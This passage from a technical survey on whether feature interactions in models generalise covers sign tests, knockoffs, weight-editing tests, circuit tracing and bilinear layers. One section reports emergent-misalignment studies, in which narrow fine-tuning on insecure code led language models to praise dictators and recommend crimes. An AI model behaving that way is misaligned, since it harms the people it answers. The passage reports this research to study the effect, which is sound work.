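Suppose 20 candidate pairs each have the same sign in ten out of ten reviews. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/512, or about 0.002, for each pair. The threshold at position 20 is 0.01, so all 20 pass. For a pair that agrees in five out of five reviews, the probability is 1/16, which the threshold doesn't reach until position 125. Five reviews are therefore enough only if more than half of the candidate pairs have a probability that low.

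Pairs from the same reviews often share words, so their results are not independent. A stricter version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, is valid under any dependence between candidates. For 200 candidates, it divides every threshold by 5.9. The 20 pairs in the example would then narrowly fail, and 23 would pass. Dependence between the reviews in which a pair occurs makes that pair's own probability too small, and neither version corrects for this.

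Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models*, found that such procedures can fail for interactions when their input probabilities are wrong. They tested ten artificial functions with 30 features, only ten of which affected the output, and set a target false discovery rate of 20 per cent. When they estimated the probabilities by random permutation, both procedures exceeded the target. The sign test is safer in this respect because its probabilities come from a simple formula, but the formula holds only with independent inputs and the right baseline.

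Their own method, Diamond, uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the statistical relationships among the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. Diamond trains a model on both the real features and the knockoffs, then ranks all pairs by interaction strength. A pair that includes a knockoff cannot be a real finding, so the user can estimate how many real-looking pairs are false from the number of knockoff pairs near the top of the ranking. The user then picks a cut-off that keeps the estimated share of false pairs below the target.

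This didn't work with standard measures of interaction strength, which also give a high score to two features that are each important but do not interact. With those measures, two real features tend to score higher than a pair that includes a knockoff. Chen, Jiang and colleagues therefore remove each feature's separate contribution from the pair's score. With this correction, Diamond stayed within the target on all the model types they tried, including transformers and tree-based models. It stayed within the target even with badly made knockoffs, but found fewer of the true interactions.

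In a dataset of 7,809 fruit fly DNA sequences, a list of well-established interactions included three of Diamond's top five for a standard neural network and all five for a transformer. It included none of the top five from either of the two permutation methods. The list is incomplete, so a pair missing from it isn't necessarily false. Some of the missing pairs may be indirect. If A interacts with B and B with C, Diamond can report A and C as a pair, and it can't distinguish indirect pairs from direct ones.

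Diamond controls errors about whether two features interact in predicting the outcome, while the sign test checks whether the interaction has a consistent sign across inputs. A pair that is strongly positive in half of the inputs and strongly negative in the other half could therefore still be a correct discovery for Diamond. Diamond also requires training a new model on twice as many features, so its findings do not directly describe an existing sentiment classifier. It handles only pairs and tends to be conservative. It could be useful for shortening a list of candidate pairs in tabular data before testing their signs in the model of interest.

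### Scoring a whole set of interactions

Instead of following one pair, Li and Zhang scored all the salient interactions in a category of inputs. Suppose a group of features S is salient and positive in m⁺ of m inputs, and salient and negative in m⁻ of them. They define its frequency and its sign agreement as

α(S) = (m⁺ + m⁻) / m

β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻).

If "not, bad" is salient in 40 of 100 reviews, positive in 36 and negative in 4, then α is 0.4 and β is 0.9. The other 60 reviews don't affect β, even if the effect there is slightly negative every time. A high β with a low α means that the interaction is rarely strong, but usually has the same sign when it is.

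Li and Zhang summarise a network by averaging β over all groups, weighted by α. This average is the share of all salient occurrences whose sign matches the majority sign of their group. It was usually above 0.8.

How impressive that is depends on how often each group is salient. If signs are random, the expected β is 0.69 for a group that is salient in five inputs and 1 for a group that is salient in only one. Suppose 200 groups are salient once and 10 groups are salient in 50 inputs each. The average over these 700 cases is then (200 × 1 + 500 × 0.56) / 700, or about 0.68, although no group has a preferred sign. Li and Zhang labelled the parts of 50 faces, so a group with α = 0.1 is salient in only five of them. They do plot β separately for five ranges of α, which helps because the more frequent groups have a lower chance level.

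The output they chose may also raise β. They measure each effect on the log odds of the correct class, for inputs from one class at a time. Their networks classify nearly all inputs correctly, so the effects in each input must usually have a positive sum. If 80 per cent of all salient effects were positive for this reason, frequent groups would have a β of about 0.8 even if sign were unrelated to group. Shuffling the effects among the groups within each input would show how much of β arises this way, because it keeps the overall share of positive effects but breaks any link between sign and group. Only the part of β above the shuffled value is evidence about specific interactions.

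The third score is the coverage of the shared list, or dictionary. If Ωₓ is the set of salient groups in input x and D_k is the dictionary of the k groups that are salient most often, coverage is

ρ(k) = average over x of |D_k ∩ Ωₓ| / |Ωₓ|

Li and Zhang's dictionaries of 30 to 100 groups covered more than 60 to 80 per cent when the threshold was 10 per cent of the largest effect in each input. When they lowered the threshold to 5 per cent, they needed 40 to 150 groups for the same coverage.

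In the 2026 test on faces and motorbikes, even a random dictionary would cover some of the salient groups. A dictionary of 100 random groups would cover about 20 per cent of the 512 groups that nine parts can form, or 39 per cent of the 256 that eight parts can form. Choosing the most frequent groups raises coverage even if groups recur only by chance. If each of 50 faces had 40 salient groups chosen at random, the 100 most frequent groups would cover about 34 per cent of them, because the dictionary would consist of whichever groups happened to recur. The reported coverage is well above 34 per cent. Building the dictionary from half of the faces and measuring coverage on the other half would remove this bias.

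Coverage can mislead in text because the same pair can occur twice in one sentence. Li and Zhang give the example "It is not too fast and not too slow", which a small convolutional network rated positive. The first "not too" had an effect of 6.49 and the second 4.87. Counting them as two inputs would add two successes from a single context.

All three scores of a trained network depend on its training data. When Li and Zhang replaced each training input x with (1 − δ)x + δe, where e is random noise, coverage and average β fell as δ increased. Wrong labels also lowered both scores. These declines don't set a level above which an interaction counts as general.

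These scores can also be uninformative when a task is too easy. When Li and Zhang coloured birds blue and backgrounds red, networks could classify the pictures by colour alone, so interactions between several parts contributed little of the total effect. A high β in such a network would summarise a few weak interactions, and we would learn almost nothing from it about how the network classifies pictures.

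Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) pool explanations in a similar way in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, but with named concepts instead of input features. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep a prediction, or whose removal changes it. For one picture of a ship, the concept "harbour" was enough. They count how often each set occurs across many images and report that a few short sets account for most of the images, including unseen ones. But the model behaves the same way on all these images, for example by classifying ships correctly. Selecting images by the model's output leaves out those in which the same concepts are present but the prediction is different. The sets also have no sign or magnitude, so they correspond more to coverage than to β.

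### Agreement between networks

Much of the recent work on whether interactions generalise compares two networks on one input. For an input x, let Ω₁ and Ω₂ be the sets of salient groups in the two networks. Li and Zhang calculate the share of the first network's groups that the second also has, |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|. This share ranged from about 0.5 to 0.95, but was usually below 0.05 for random sets of the same size.

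Stronger interactions were more likely to be shared. For two VGG-13 image classifiers trained from different starting weights, the shared proportion was 0.61 when the first network's threshold was 5 per cent of its largest effect, and 0.95 when it was 30 per cent. Adversarial training, which prepares a network for deliberately misleading inputs, raised these figures to 0.66 and 0.98.

Random sets that ignore group size are too easy a comparison. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that networks learn interactions between a few features first and add larger groups later. Nine parts form only 45 groups of one or two. If two networks each had 30 salient groups drawn at random from those 45, they would share about 67 per cent of them by chance. This is an extreme case, but a fair baseline should have the same mix of group sizes as the networks. The measure also ignores sign, so two networks count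 as agreeing if "not, bad" is strongly positive in one and strongly negative in the other.

Even for a single network, two descriptions of its interactions can disagree. Many of these studies now divide a network's output into AND interactions, which need all the features in a group, and OR interactions, which need at least one. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out that this division is ambiguous. For two features that are either on or off, "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅. This can be reported as a single OR interaction of +1, or as two separate effects of +1 each and an AND interaction of −1. Both versions reproduce every output, but they give the pair's interaction opposite signs.

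The usual way to choose a version is to search for the one with the smallest total effect. Chen, Lou and colleagues ran this search twice on the same sentence with the language model BERT, changing only the starting values. The two lists of the 100 strongest interactions overlapped by only 21 per cent. So a difference between two reviews may come from the starting values rather than the reviews' contexts. Running the method several times on one review shows how much disagreement to expect from the starting values alone. A directly computed second difference avoids this problem because its formula has no starting values.

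They choose the version that makes the interactions as similar as possible across several networks. This gives more stable lists, but the method itself then produces some of the agreement between those networks. An independent check would need a network that wasn't used to choose the version.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, use a second network as a substitute for new inputs. An earlier definition counted an interaction as generalisable if it occurred often in test data and consistently favoured the same class, but they argue that searching many test samples is too demanding, especially with text. They instead train a baseline network on the test data, run it on the original input and check whether the interaction has a salient effect of the same sign. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) used a similar method for faces and motorbikes.

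Using this measure, He and colleagues report that networks go through three phases in training. In the first, they lose many interactions that do not generalise and learn a few simple ones that do. In the second, they learn more complex interactions, which generalise less well. In the third, they learn some that hardly generalise at all, and the gap between training and test error widens. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reach a compatible result using only one network. They compared the interactions found in training inputs with those found in test inputs and saw less overlap for larger groups of features. This comparison is closer to the question about "not" and "bad", because both sets of inputs go through the same model.

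The objection about computation applies to a search for every salient interaction in a large test set. It is a weak objection to testing one named pair, which takes four runs of the model per review. The substitute also assumes that the baseline network learns whatever interactions the test data contain. Even if it does, the substitute doesn't require running the original model on a second review.

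Agreement between networks is therefore evidence about the task as much as about the model. Two classifiers trained on film reviews may both learn that "not bad" is mild praise because reviewers use it that way, and both may get it wrong in long sentences. An interaction peculiar to one network can also hold across all of that network's inputs. If a second classifier gave "too, bad" a negative sign, the interaction would fail every test of transfer between networks, but it could still be positive in every review given to the first classifier.

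## Testing the claim through the model's parameters

Even if "not" and "bad" have a positive joint effect in 95 of 100 reviews, the model may contain several separate rules that happen to agree, and counting signs can't distinguish these from a single rule. The difference matters for untested reviews, because a single rule probably extends to them, while a separate rule for, say, short newspaper reviews might not. Tsang and colleagues therefore apply the second condition of their definition of a global explanation. They change the model's parameters to reverse the interaction at one input and check whether it also reverses at the others.

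### How the editing test works

The test assumes that a network represents similar things in similar ways. Tsang and colleagues appeal to the manifold hypothesis, which holds that similar data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They suggest that a network may represent similar interactions on one such surface. If so, changing the weights that produce the "not bad" interaction in one review would change it in every review where it occurs. If the network instead used separate rules for different reviews, the interaction would change only in the reviews that use the edited rule.

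The test has five steps:

1. Choose one review in which Mahé has detected the interaction. Keep the surrogate from that explanation and the altered copies of the review.
2. In the surrogate, replace the interaction's term g with −c·g, where c is a positive number. Leave all the other terms unchanged.
3. Use the altered surrogate to calculate a new score for each copy of the review.
4. Fine-tune the original model on these copies, which means continuing its training so that its outputs move towards the new scores.
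5. Run Mahé on the other reviews again and count how often the interaction now has the opposite sign.

For the invented "not bad" classifier, c = 3 gives these new scores:

| Words present | Original score | Linear part | g | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | −0.275 | +0.375 | −1.4 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 0.175 | −0.375 | 1.3 |
| "bad" | −0.7 | −0.325 | −0.375 | 0.8 |
| "not" and "bad" | 0.5 | 0.125 | +0.375 | −1.0 |

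The second difference changes from 1.5 to −1.0 − 1.3 − 0.8 − 1.4 = −4.5, which is −3 times its original value. But the score for "bad" alone also changes, from −0.7 to +0.8, so fine-tuning would train the model to score "bad" as positive. This happens because g isn't zero when only one of the two words is present. The numbers would differ in a longer sentence, but an edit meant to reverse one interaction could still alter the separate effects of its words.

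Tsang and colleagues used values of c from 3 to 4, which makes a reversal elsewhere easier to achieve. Suppose the interaction has the same size g in another review, and a share t of the edit's effect carries over to that review. The edit changes the interaction by −(c + 1)g, so in the other review it becomes

g − t(c + 1)g.

This has the opposite sign to g whenever t is greater than 1/(c + 1). The fraction of the change that carries over must therefore exceed a half when c = 1, but only a quarter when c = 3 and a fifth when c = 4. So a model that handles different reviews mostly with separate weights could still show a reversal in every review.

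### The results from 2018

In the translation model, Tsang and colleagues made a separate edit for each of the eight word pairs that lead to *cet*, each time at a single sentence. Every attribution was positive before the edits, and 93 to 100 per cent were negative afterwards, depending on the pair. The percentages imply four exceptions in 247 detections. The sentiment model's interactions also changed sign in almost all other sentences, and in the DNA model, CACGTG went from always positive to always negative. In the image model, negative interactions became positive on new backgrounds.

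The reversals in the sentiment model were less consistent when Tsang and colleagues made the edits with a linear or tree-based surrogate. The outcome therefore depends on how well the surrogate describes the interaction as well as on how the model stores it.

The sets of sentences before and after an edit differed, because Mahé counts only sentences in which it detects the interaction. It detected "this, album" in 24 sentences before the edit and 40 after, and "this, arrangement" in 22 before and 36 after. If the pool of sentences stayed the same, at least 16 of the 40 sentences for "this, album" had no detected interaction for the edit to reverse. The large value of c may explain the increase, since it makes the new interaction stronger than the old one and so easier to detect.

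The edits also made the models slightly worse. The sentiment model's accuracy fell by 1.5 per cent on average, and the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell by 2.7 per cent. Tsang and colleagues conclude that the sentiment model's original representation stays largely intact. But accuracy averaged over a whole test set barely reflects how the model handles a rare pair. If "not" and "bad" occur together in 1 per cent of the test sentences, getting all of those sentences wrong would lower accuracy by at most one percentage point. Any further loss would have to come from sentences that don't contain the pair, which the edit wasn't supposed to affect.

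In two of the published translations, *cet* disappeared after an edit because the model used different wording. The translation of "This event" changed from "Cet événement" to "Cette rencontre" ("this meeting"). *Rencontre* is feminine, so *cette* is correct, and the model still follows the grammatical rule. In the other sentence, the translation of "this article" changed from "cet article" to "présent article" ("present article"), which needs no word for "this".

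In the third example, the edited model mistranslates "This incident made it into the music video" as "C'est pas mal du tout ca!" ("That's not bad at all!"). *Cet* is gone here too, so a test based only on *cet* can't distinguish this failure from the two acceptable translations.

These examples suggest the edits may have taught the model to avoid *cet*, at least in sentences like these. Tsang and colleagues don't report whether the edit for "this, event" also reversed "this, article". If it did, the model might have one rule for all such nouns, or the edit might have made *cet* less likely everywhere. Checking sentences in which *cet* translates "that" would help tell these explanations apart.

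### Other reasons an edit can spread

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a model that praised dictators and recommended crimes after training on 6,000 examples. Framing the same code as material for a security course largely removed the broad effect.

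That paper traces the effect to a small set of directions that existed in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Four unrelated training domains shared these directions.

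This supports part of the reasoning behind the editing test, since the narrow change spread through something the model already used across inputs. But that shared part was a general persona, unrelated to code in particular. Likewise, an edit to "not bad" might spread because it changes how the sentiment model treats every negation, or even how positive its scores are in general. Either change would reverse the sign of "not, bad" in other reviews.

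*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models' activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts. An editing test should therefore allow for some change even in reviews that contain neither "not" nor "bad". *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question why narrow fine-tuning produces coherent changes that carry over to other tasks rather than just scattered errors.

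These studies show that an edit can spread widely without a shared rule for the edited behaviour itself. They used language models that write whole answers, so they don't show how far an edit spreads in a small sentiment classifier from 2018.

Fine-tuning can also create a shared rule. Suppose a model has separate weights for "not bad" in short and long reviews. Fine-tuning on a short review might strengthen a unit that detects both words in any review and lowers the score. The interaction would then reverse everywhere, and the model would pass the test even though it originally stored the rule twice.

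Conversely, a failed reversal doesn't prove that the model had separate rules. All the training copies come from one review, so if that review is about a "bland" film, the model could learn an exception that applies only when "bland" is present and keep the original rule everywhere else.

### What a successful edit shows about the original model

Two studies of where language models store information found that successful edits can be poor evidence of how a model worked before the edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gets right. They located each fact by causal tracing: they added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restored the original internal state at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.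 They then edited the weights at different layers to make the model give a false answer.

At every layer tested except the last, the edits achieved on average more than 96 per cent of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. An edit could therefore replace a fact at a layer where tracing found little sign of it. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the task that resembled causal tracing more closely. In one, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

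Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added a comparison with random locations. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. An established method had picked out 16 heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a fixed vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while adding one at 16 random heads usually had little effect. This looked like strong evidence that the chosen heads had a special role in truthfulness.

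Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to work as well as possible. Editing the 16 chosen heads this way worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, but editing random sets of 16 heads often worked equally well. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five were just as effective. The earlier difference between chosen and random heads had come mainly from the weak editing method.

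Tsang and colleagues make no claim about where in the model the interaction is stored, so neither result refutes their test. But they also infer how the model worked from the effects of changing it. A reversal in every review shows that fine-tuning can produce a general change. To show that the change depends on a mechanism the model already had, they would need to find that similar edits spread less when the model has no such mechanism.

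### The missing controls

The most direct control is to make the same edit to a pair with no detected interaction. Suppose "film" and "long" have a second difference close to zero in the chosen review and in most others. Their own term g would also be close to zero, so multiplying it by −c would change nothing. The researcher instead takes g from "not" and "bad", applies it to the presence or absence of "film" and "long", and fine-tunes the model to give the new pair a strong negative interaction in one review. If the interaction also appears in most other reviews that contain both words, the edit can have a general effect without a pre-existing shared rule.

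Another control uses the model with the "not, bad" edit and measures interactions that the edit should have left alone. Hase and colleagues ran a similar check after editing a fact about Paris. They tested whether the change extended to paraphrases of the prompt and whether the model's answers about Marseille stayed the same. For "not" and "bad", the researcher would check pairs such as "falls, flat" and "still, love". "Never, bad" is less suitable because a model might use the same mechanism for "never" and "not". The researcher should decide which pairs ought to change before making the edit.

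A third comparison tests the effect of the edit's size, since any fine-tuning on thousands of copies of one review might disturb a model enough to reverse some signs. The researcher can calculate how much the edit changes each copy's score, shuffle these changes among the copies, and fine-tune on the resulting scores until the weights have moved as far as they did in the real edit. Shuffling keeps the overall size of the changes but removes their connection to "not" and "bad". Another run should use the surrogate's scores without any reversal, because these already differ from the model's own scores and could change the model by themselves.

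The experiment by Wang and Veitch shows why the control edits must be as effective as the real one. If the edit to "film" and "long" barely works in its own review, its failure to affect other reviews is uninformative. The real and control edits should produce second differences of similar size in the reviews used for fine-tuning.

All the measurements should use second differences in the same reviews before and after the edit, including reviews where Mahé detects nothing. The size of the change matters as well as the sign. Suppose the second difference falls from 1.5 to −4.5 in the edited review and from 1.2 to −0.3 in another. Both signs have reversed, but the changes are 6 and 1.5, so only a quarter of the edit's effect carried over to the second review. Weak interactions reverse more easily than strong ones, so before the edit the control pairs should have second differences about as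 large as those of "not" and "bad".

Suppose the edit reverses the interaction between "not" and "bad" in 95 per cent of other reviews, and reverses the interactions between control pairs in 10 per cent of the reviews that contain them. This would be good evidence that the edit changed something specific to "not" and "bad" that the model uses in most reviews. The edit with "film" and "long" would still be needed to determine whether the model already had this shared mechanism or acquired it during fine-tuning.

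If the figures were 95 per cent for the target and 80 per cent for the controls, the edit would have reversed most interactions of any kind. The gap of 15 percentage points might be due to a difference in the initial size of the interactions. The target figure is the same in both cases, and Tsang and colleagues report only a target figure, so readers can't tell which case their results resemble.

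Testing on many reviews doesn't make up for making only a few edits. If one round of fine-tuning damages the model, all 100 test reviews will show the damage. The researcher should therefore repeat the edit from several starting reviews and make equivalent edits to many control pairs. If the edit spreads further for "not, bad" than for any of 19 comparable control pairs, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 20.

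### Connections that are the same for every prompt

A researcher can also try to read a general rule directly from the weights instead of changing them. A trained model's weights are the same for every input, so a rule found there would not depend on which test reviews were chosen. Finding such a rule is difficult because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Circuit Tracing* by replacing parts of a language model with a more readable substitute. They train a large set of artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons (the layers that process each word position separately). Each artificial neuron represents an internal feature, such as "the next word is probably the name of a game", rather than an input feature, such as the word "not". The largest set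 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features.

For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how the active internal features influence one another and the output. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The influences on t add up to its input before an activation threshold is applied. Part of w(s→t) depends on how attention moves information between the words of that prompt, and the method keeps this attention pattern fixed. An attribution graph is therefore a local explanation, and its connections may be different for another prompt.

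Another part of the connection doesn't depend on the prompt. Feature s adds a vector to the model's internal state, and feature t reads that state along a particular direction. The dot product of the vector and the direction is a virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call such connections global weights. These weights don't include influence that passes through attention or other internal features.

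In their graph for the prompt "36+59", Ameisen and colleagues found internal features that combine a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, and others that estimate the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. To look beyond this prompt, they examined the global weights between all internal features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for "36+59".

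A researcher would want this kind of generalisation for "not" and "bad". But nobody can list every possible film review, so it isn't clear how to restrict the internal features in the same way. The substitute also imitates the model imperfectly. A substitute built for a smaller, 18-layer model had the same most likely next word as the original on about half of a varied set of test prompts. A rule in the substitute's weights might not exist in the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues check important connections by altering internal features in the original and measuring the effects.

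### Interference between connections

Without a restriction like the one for addition, many virtual weights are misleading. A model represents far more features than its internal state has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights. They suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to describing a model's circuits globally, and say they studied attribution graphs largely to avoid it.

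*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer model. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. In practice, other parts of the model almost always outweigh this connection, but someone who read only the weights would think it was the model's most important rule about "IN".

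The study found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't solve the problem. It measured how much each weight affected the model's predictions across about 537 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 0.01 nats, but some of the most influential remaining weights were harmful. The original model has 2.9 million parameters. The expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights, and more than 2.9 million of these seem to be helpful.

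A large model has far more possible connections. Thirty million internal features form about 450 trillion pairs, so testing the effect of removing each connection isn't practical. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction, which multiplies the virtual weight V by a measure of how often both features are active:

corrected weight = V · E[a(s)a(t)] / E[a(t)].

Here E is an average over a large sample of text. If the two features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. The correction makes many lists of connections easier to understand, but it can give a high rank to a tiny virtual weight between features that often occur together. It also works poorly for connections that suppress a feature, which is a disadvantage when studying negation.

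The correction also requires input data, so its result still depends on which inputs are chosen, even though the virtual weights are the same for every input. If the sample contains no reviews of silent films, the correction can remove a connection that matters only in those reviews.

### A connection is not an interaction

If one internal feature represents "not" and another represents "bad", strong connections from both to a third feature t don't show that the two words interact. The two features' contributions are added before t's activation threshold is applied, and a sum has a second difference of zero.

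Ameisen and colleagues describe a consequence of this for addition. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, and the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It must then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because its inputs in these two cases add up to the same total as its inputs in the first two. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore needs an intermediate step.

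An interaction can arise when the feature's activation has a threshold. Suppose "not" and "bad" each contribute 1 to the input of t. If the total is above 1.5, the activation equals the total, and otherwise it is zero. The interaction then depends on how much the rest of the review contributes:

| Input from the rest of the review | Neither word | One word | Both words | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
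| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Both connections have a weight of 1 in every review, but the interaction is positive in one context, negative in another and absent in the third. Fixed connections can therefore produce an interaction that holds only in some contexts. To predict the interaction's sign, the researcher also has to know what else contributes to t and how close the total is to the threshold.

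### Bilinear layers

In some networks, the interaction between two inputs of a layer can be read exactly from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study layers that multiply two weighted sums and use no threshold. If w and v are the two sets of weights for one unit, its output is

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …).

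When x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, their second difference is always w₁v₂ + w₂v₁. For example, let w = (1, 2) and v = (3, −1). The output is 0 with neither input, 3 with the first alone, −2 with the second alone and 6 with both, so the second difference is 6 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. If a third input adds 1 to each sum, the four outputs become 1, 8, 0 and 12, but the second difference is still 12 − 8 − 0 + 1 = 5.

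When a layer multiplies two sums of its inputs, the result contains only squares and products of pairs. It has no three-way terms through which another input could change a pair's effect, so the interaction is the same in every context. For a single layer of this kind, this settles the claim for all inputs without sampling.

Pearce and colleagues found a related form of negation in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. A feature in the fourth layer is active at words such as "not" and makes the model more likely to predict positive words such as "good" and "safe" next. The weights show that the feature depends on a product of two kinds of input, one representing negation and the other an expectation of a negative word. Neither has much effect alone. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it doesn't show how often such clear interactions occur. The example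 also concerns which word the model predicts after "not", while the claim about film reviews concerns the sentiment score of a text that contains "not" and "bad".

Their description of the feature is also approximate. The matrix of pairwise terms has two especially large components, and the activation calculated from these two alone correlates at 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. The two components therefore account for about 44 and 58 per cent of the variance, respectively.

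The exact result applies to one layer and its immediate inputs. A second bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of the first, so up to four of the original inputs can interact. With six layers in sequence, up to 64 could interact, even without attention. Pearce and colleagues also describe the layer using internal features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network whose training depends on a set of texts. The autoencoder applies a threshold to the layer's output, so the way inputs interact to activate a feature can again depend on context.

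Bilinear layers also have to be part of the model from the start or replace its existing layers through further training. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than commonly used layers when trained on the same amount of data. But the exact formula can't be applied to an existing classifier such as Sentiment-LSTM, which has different nonlinear functions.

For a model with ordinary layers, the weights are more useful for finding contexts to test. Suppose an internal feature responds to "not" and "bad" and also has a strong connection from a feature that represents "bland". Then "bland" might push the first feature past a threshold and change the interaction. The researcher can look for reviews with all three words and compute the second difference of "not" and "bad" in each. If it is the same as in comparable reviews without "bland", the connection may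 be interference.

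## Finding the region where the explanation holds

A test often gives a mixed result. Suppose a researcher computes the second difference of "not" and "bad" in 100 reviews and finds that it is positive in 70. The claim that it is positive in at least 90 per cent of reviews fails, but the 30 exceptions may have something in common. For example, 34 of the reviews might also contain a word for boring, such as "bland" or "dull", with the second difference positive in only 7 of those (about 20 per cent) but in 63 of the other 66 (95 per cent).

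The overall figure of 70 per cent describes neither group. It is more useful to report that the effect is positive in 95 per cent of the reviews without a word for boring, which are two thirds of the reviews with the pair, and in only 20 per cent of the remaining third. In that third, the explanation fails because the interaction usually reverses, as it did when feature 3 was present in the earlier example. If the figure were 50 per cent, the sign would be unpredictable in those reviews.

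### Looking for what separates the two groups

To find such a split, the researcher makes a table with one row per review. One column gives the second difference, and the others describe the context: the review's length and source, the number of words between "not" and "bad", the model's output with both words hidden, and whether each common word is present. The context columns must not depend on the interaction, because a region defined as "reviews in which the joint effect is large and positive" would have 100 per cent agreement by definition.

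A decision tree can then search the table by trying every split on every context column and measuring how mixed the resulting groups are. The measure is often the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive signs in a group. For all 100 reviews, the impurity is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Splitting on words for boring gives 0.09 in the larger group and 0.33 in the smaller, a weighted average of 0.17. The tree keeps the split with the lowest average and can then divide each group again.

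The split shows only that the sign of the effect is correlated with the word "dull". Reviews that call a film dull may also be longer or come mostly from one website. To test whether the word itself matters, the researcher can replace "dull" with a neutral word in the 27 reviews without a positive effect, and add "dull" to some of the 63 reviews with a positive effect. If the sign changes in both cases, the word matters. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something else that those reviews share.

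### Precision and coverage

Anchors, the method that looks for features sufficient to fix a prediction, already reports its results in a similar form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction f(x) with a rule A, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'". Two numbers describe the rule:

precision = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage = P(z satisfies A)

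The anchors algorithm looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably reach a target precision. In a user study, people shown anchors predicted a model's behaviour on unseen inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than people shown linear explanations or no explanation.

The documentation of Alibi, a software library for explaining models, shows why coverage helps. LIME scores the word "not" as positive in one sentence and negative in another, and a reader can't tell which score applies to a third sentence. An anchor requires "good" or "bad" to occur with "not", so the reader knows which sentences it applies to.

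Tsang and colleagues object that Anchors ties such a rule to the prediction, and a positive interaction doesn't guarantee that prediction. A rule can also have high precision without any interaction. In a purely additive model, "superb" alone might make nearly every prediction positive, so the rule "superb, film" would have high precision even though the two words don't interact.

Anchors was designed to explain predictions, so applying it to an interaction means changing what the rule describes. Precision and coverage can still be used. Precision becomes the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the second difference has the claimed sign. In the example, precision is 95 per cent and coverage is 66 per cent of the reviews that contain the pair. If only 9 per cent of all film reviews contain the pair, as in the sampling plan, the rule covers about 6 per cent of all reviews. A report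 should therefore state which inputs the coverage refers to.

### The largest cube around one input

Another approach starts from the explained input and measures how far the explanation extends. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, apply the explanation computed at x₀ to another input x and compare the result, e(x), with the model's output, g(x). Their usual quality measure is fidelity:

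q(x) = 1 − |g(x) − e(x)|

They then look for the largest hypercube centred on x₀ in which fidelity is at least θ everywhere. A hypercube of half-width w contains every input whose features each differ from those of x₀ by at most w. They set θ to 0.75 in their main experiments.

The Ecertify algorithm tests a cube by running the model at up to Q points in it. If fidelity is at least θ at all of them, the algorithm certifies the cube and tries one twice as wide, or, if a larger cube has already failed, one with a width halfway between the two. If fidelity falls below θ at any point, it tries a width halfway between the failed cube and the largest certified so far. Each test samples only the part of the cube outside the largest one already certified. The search stops after a fixed number of tests, ten in the paper's experiments.

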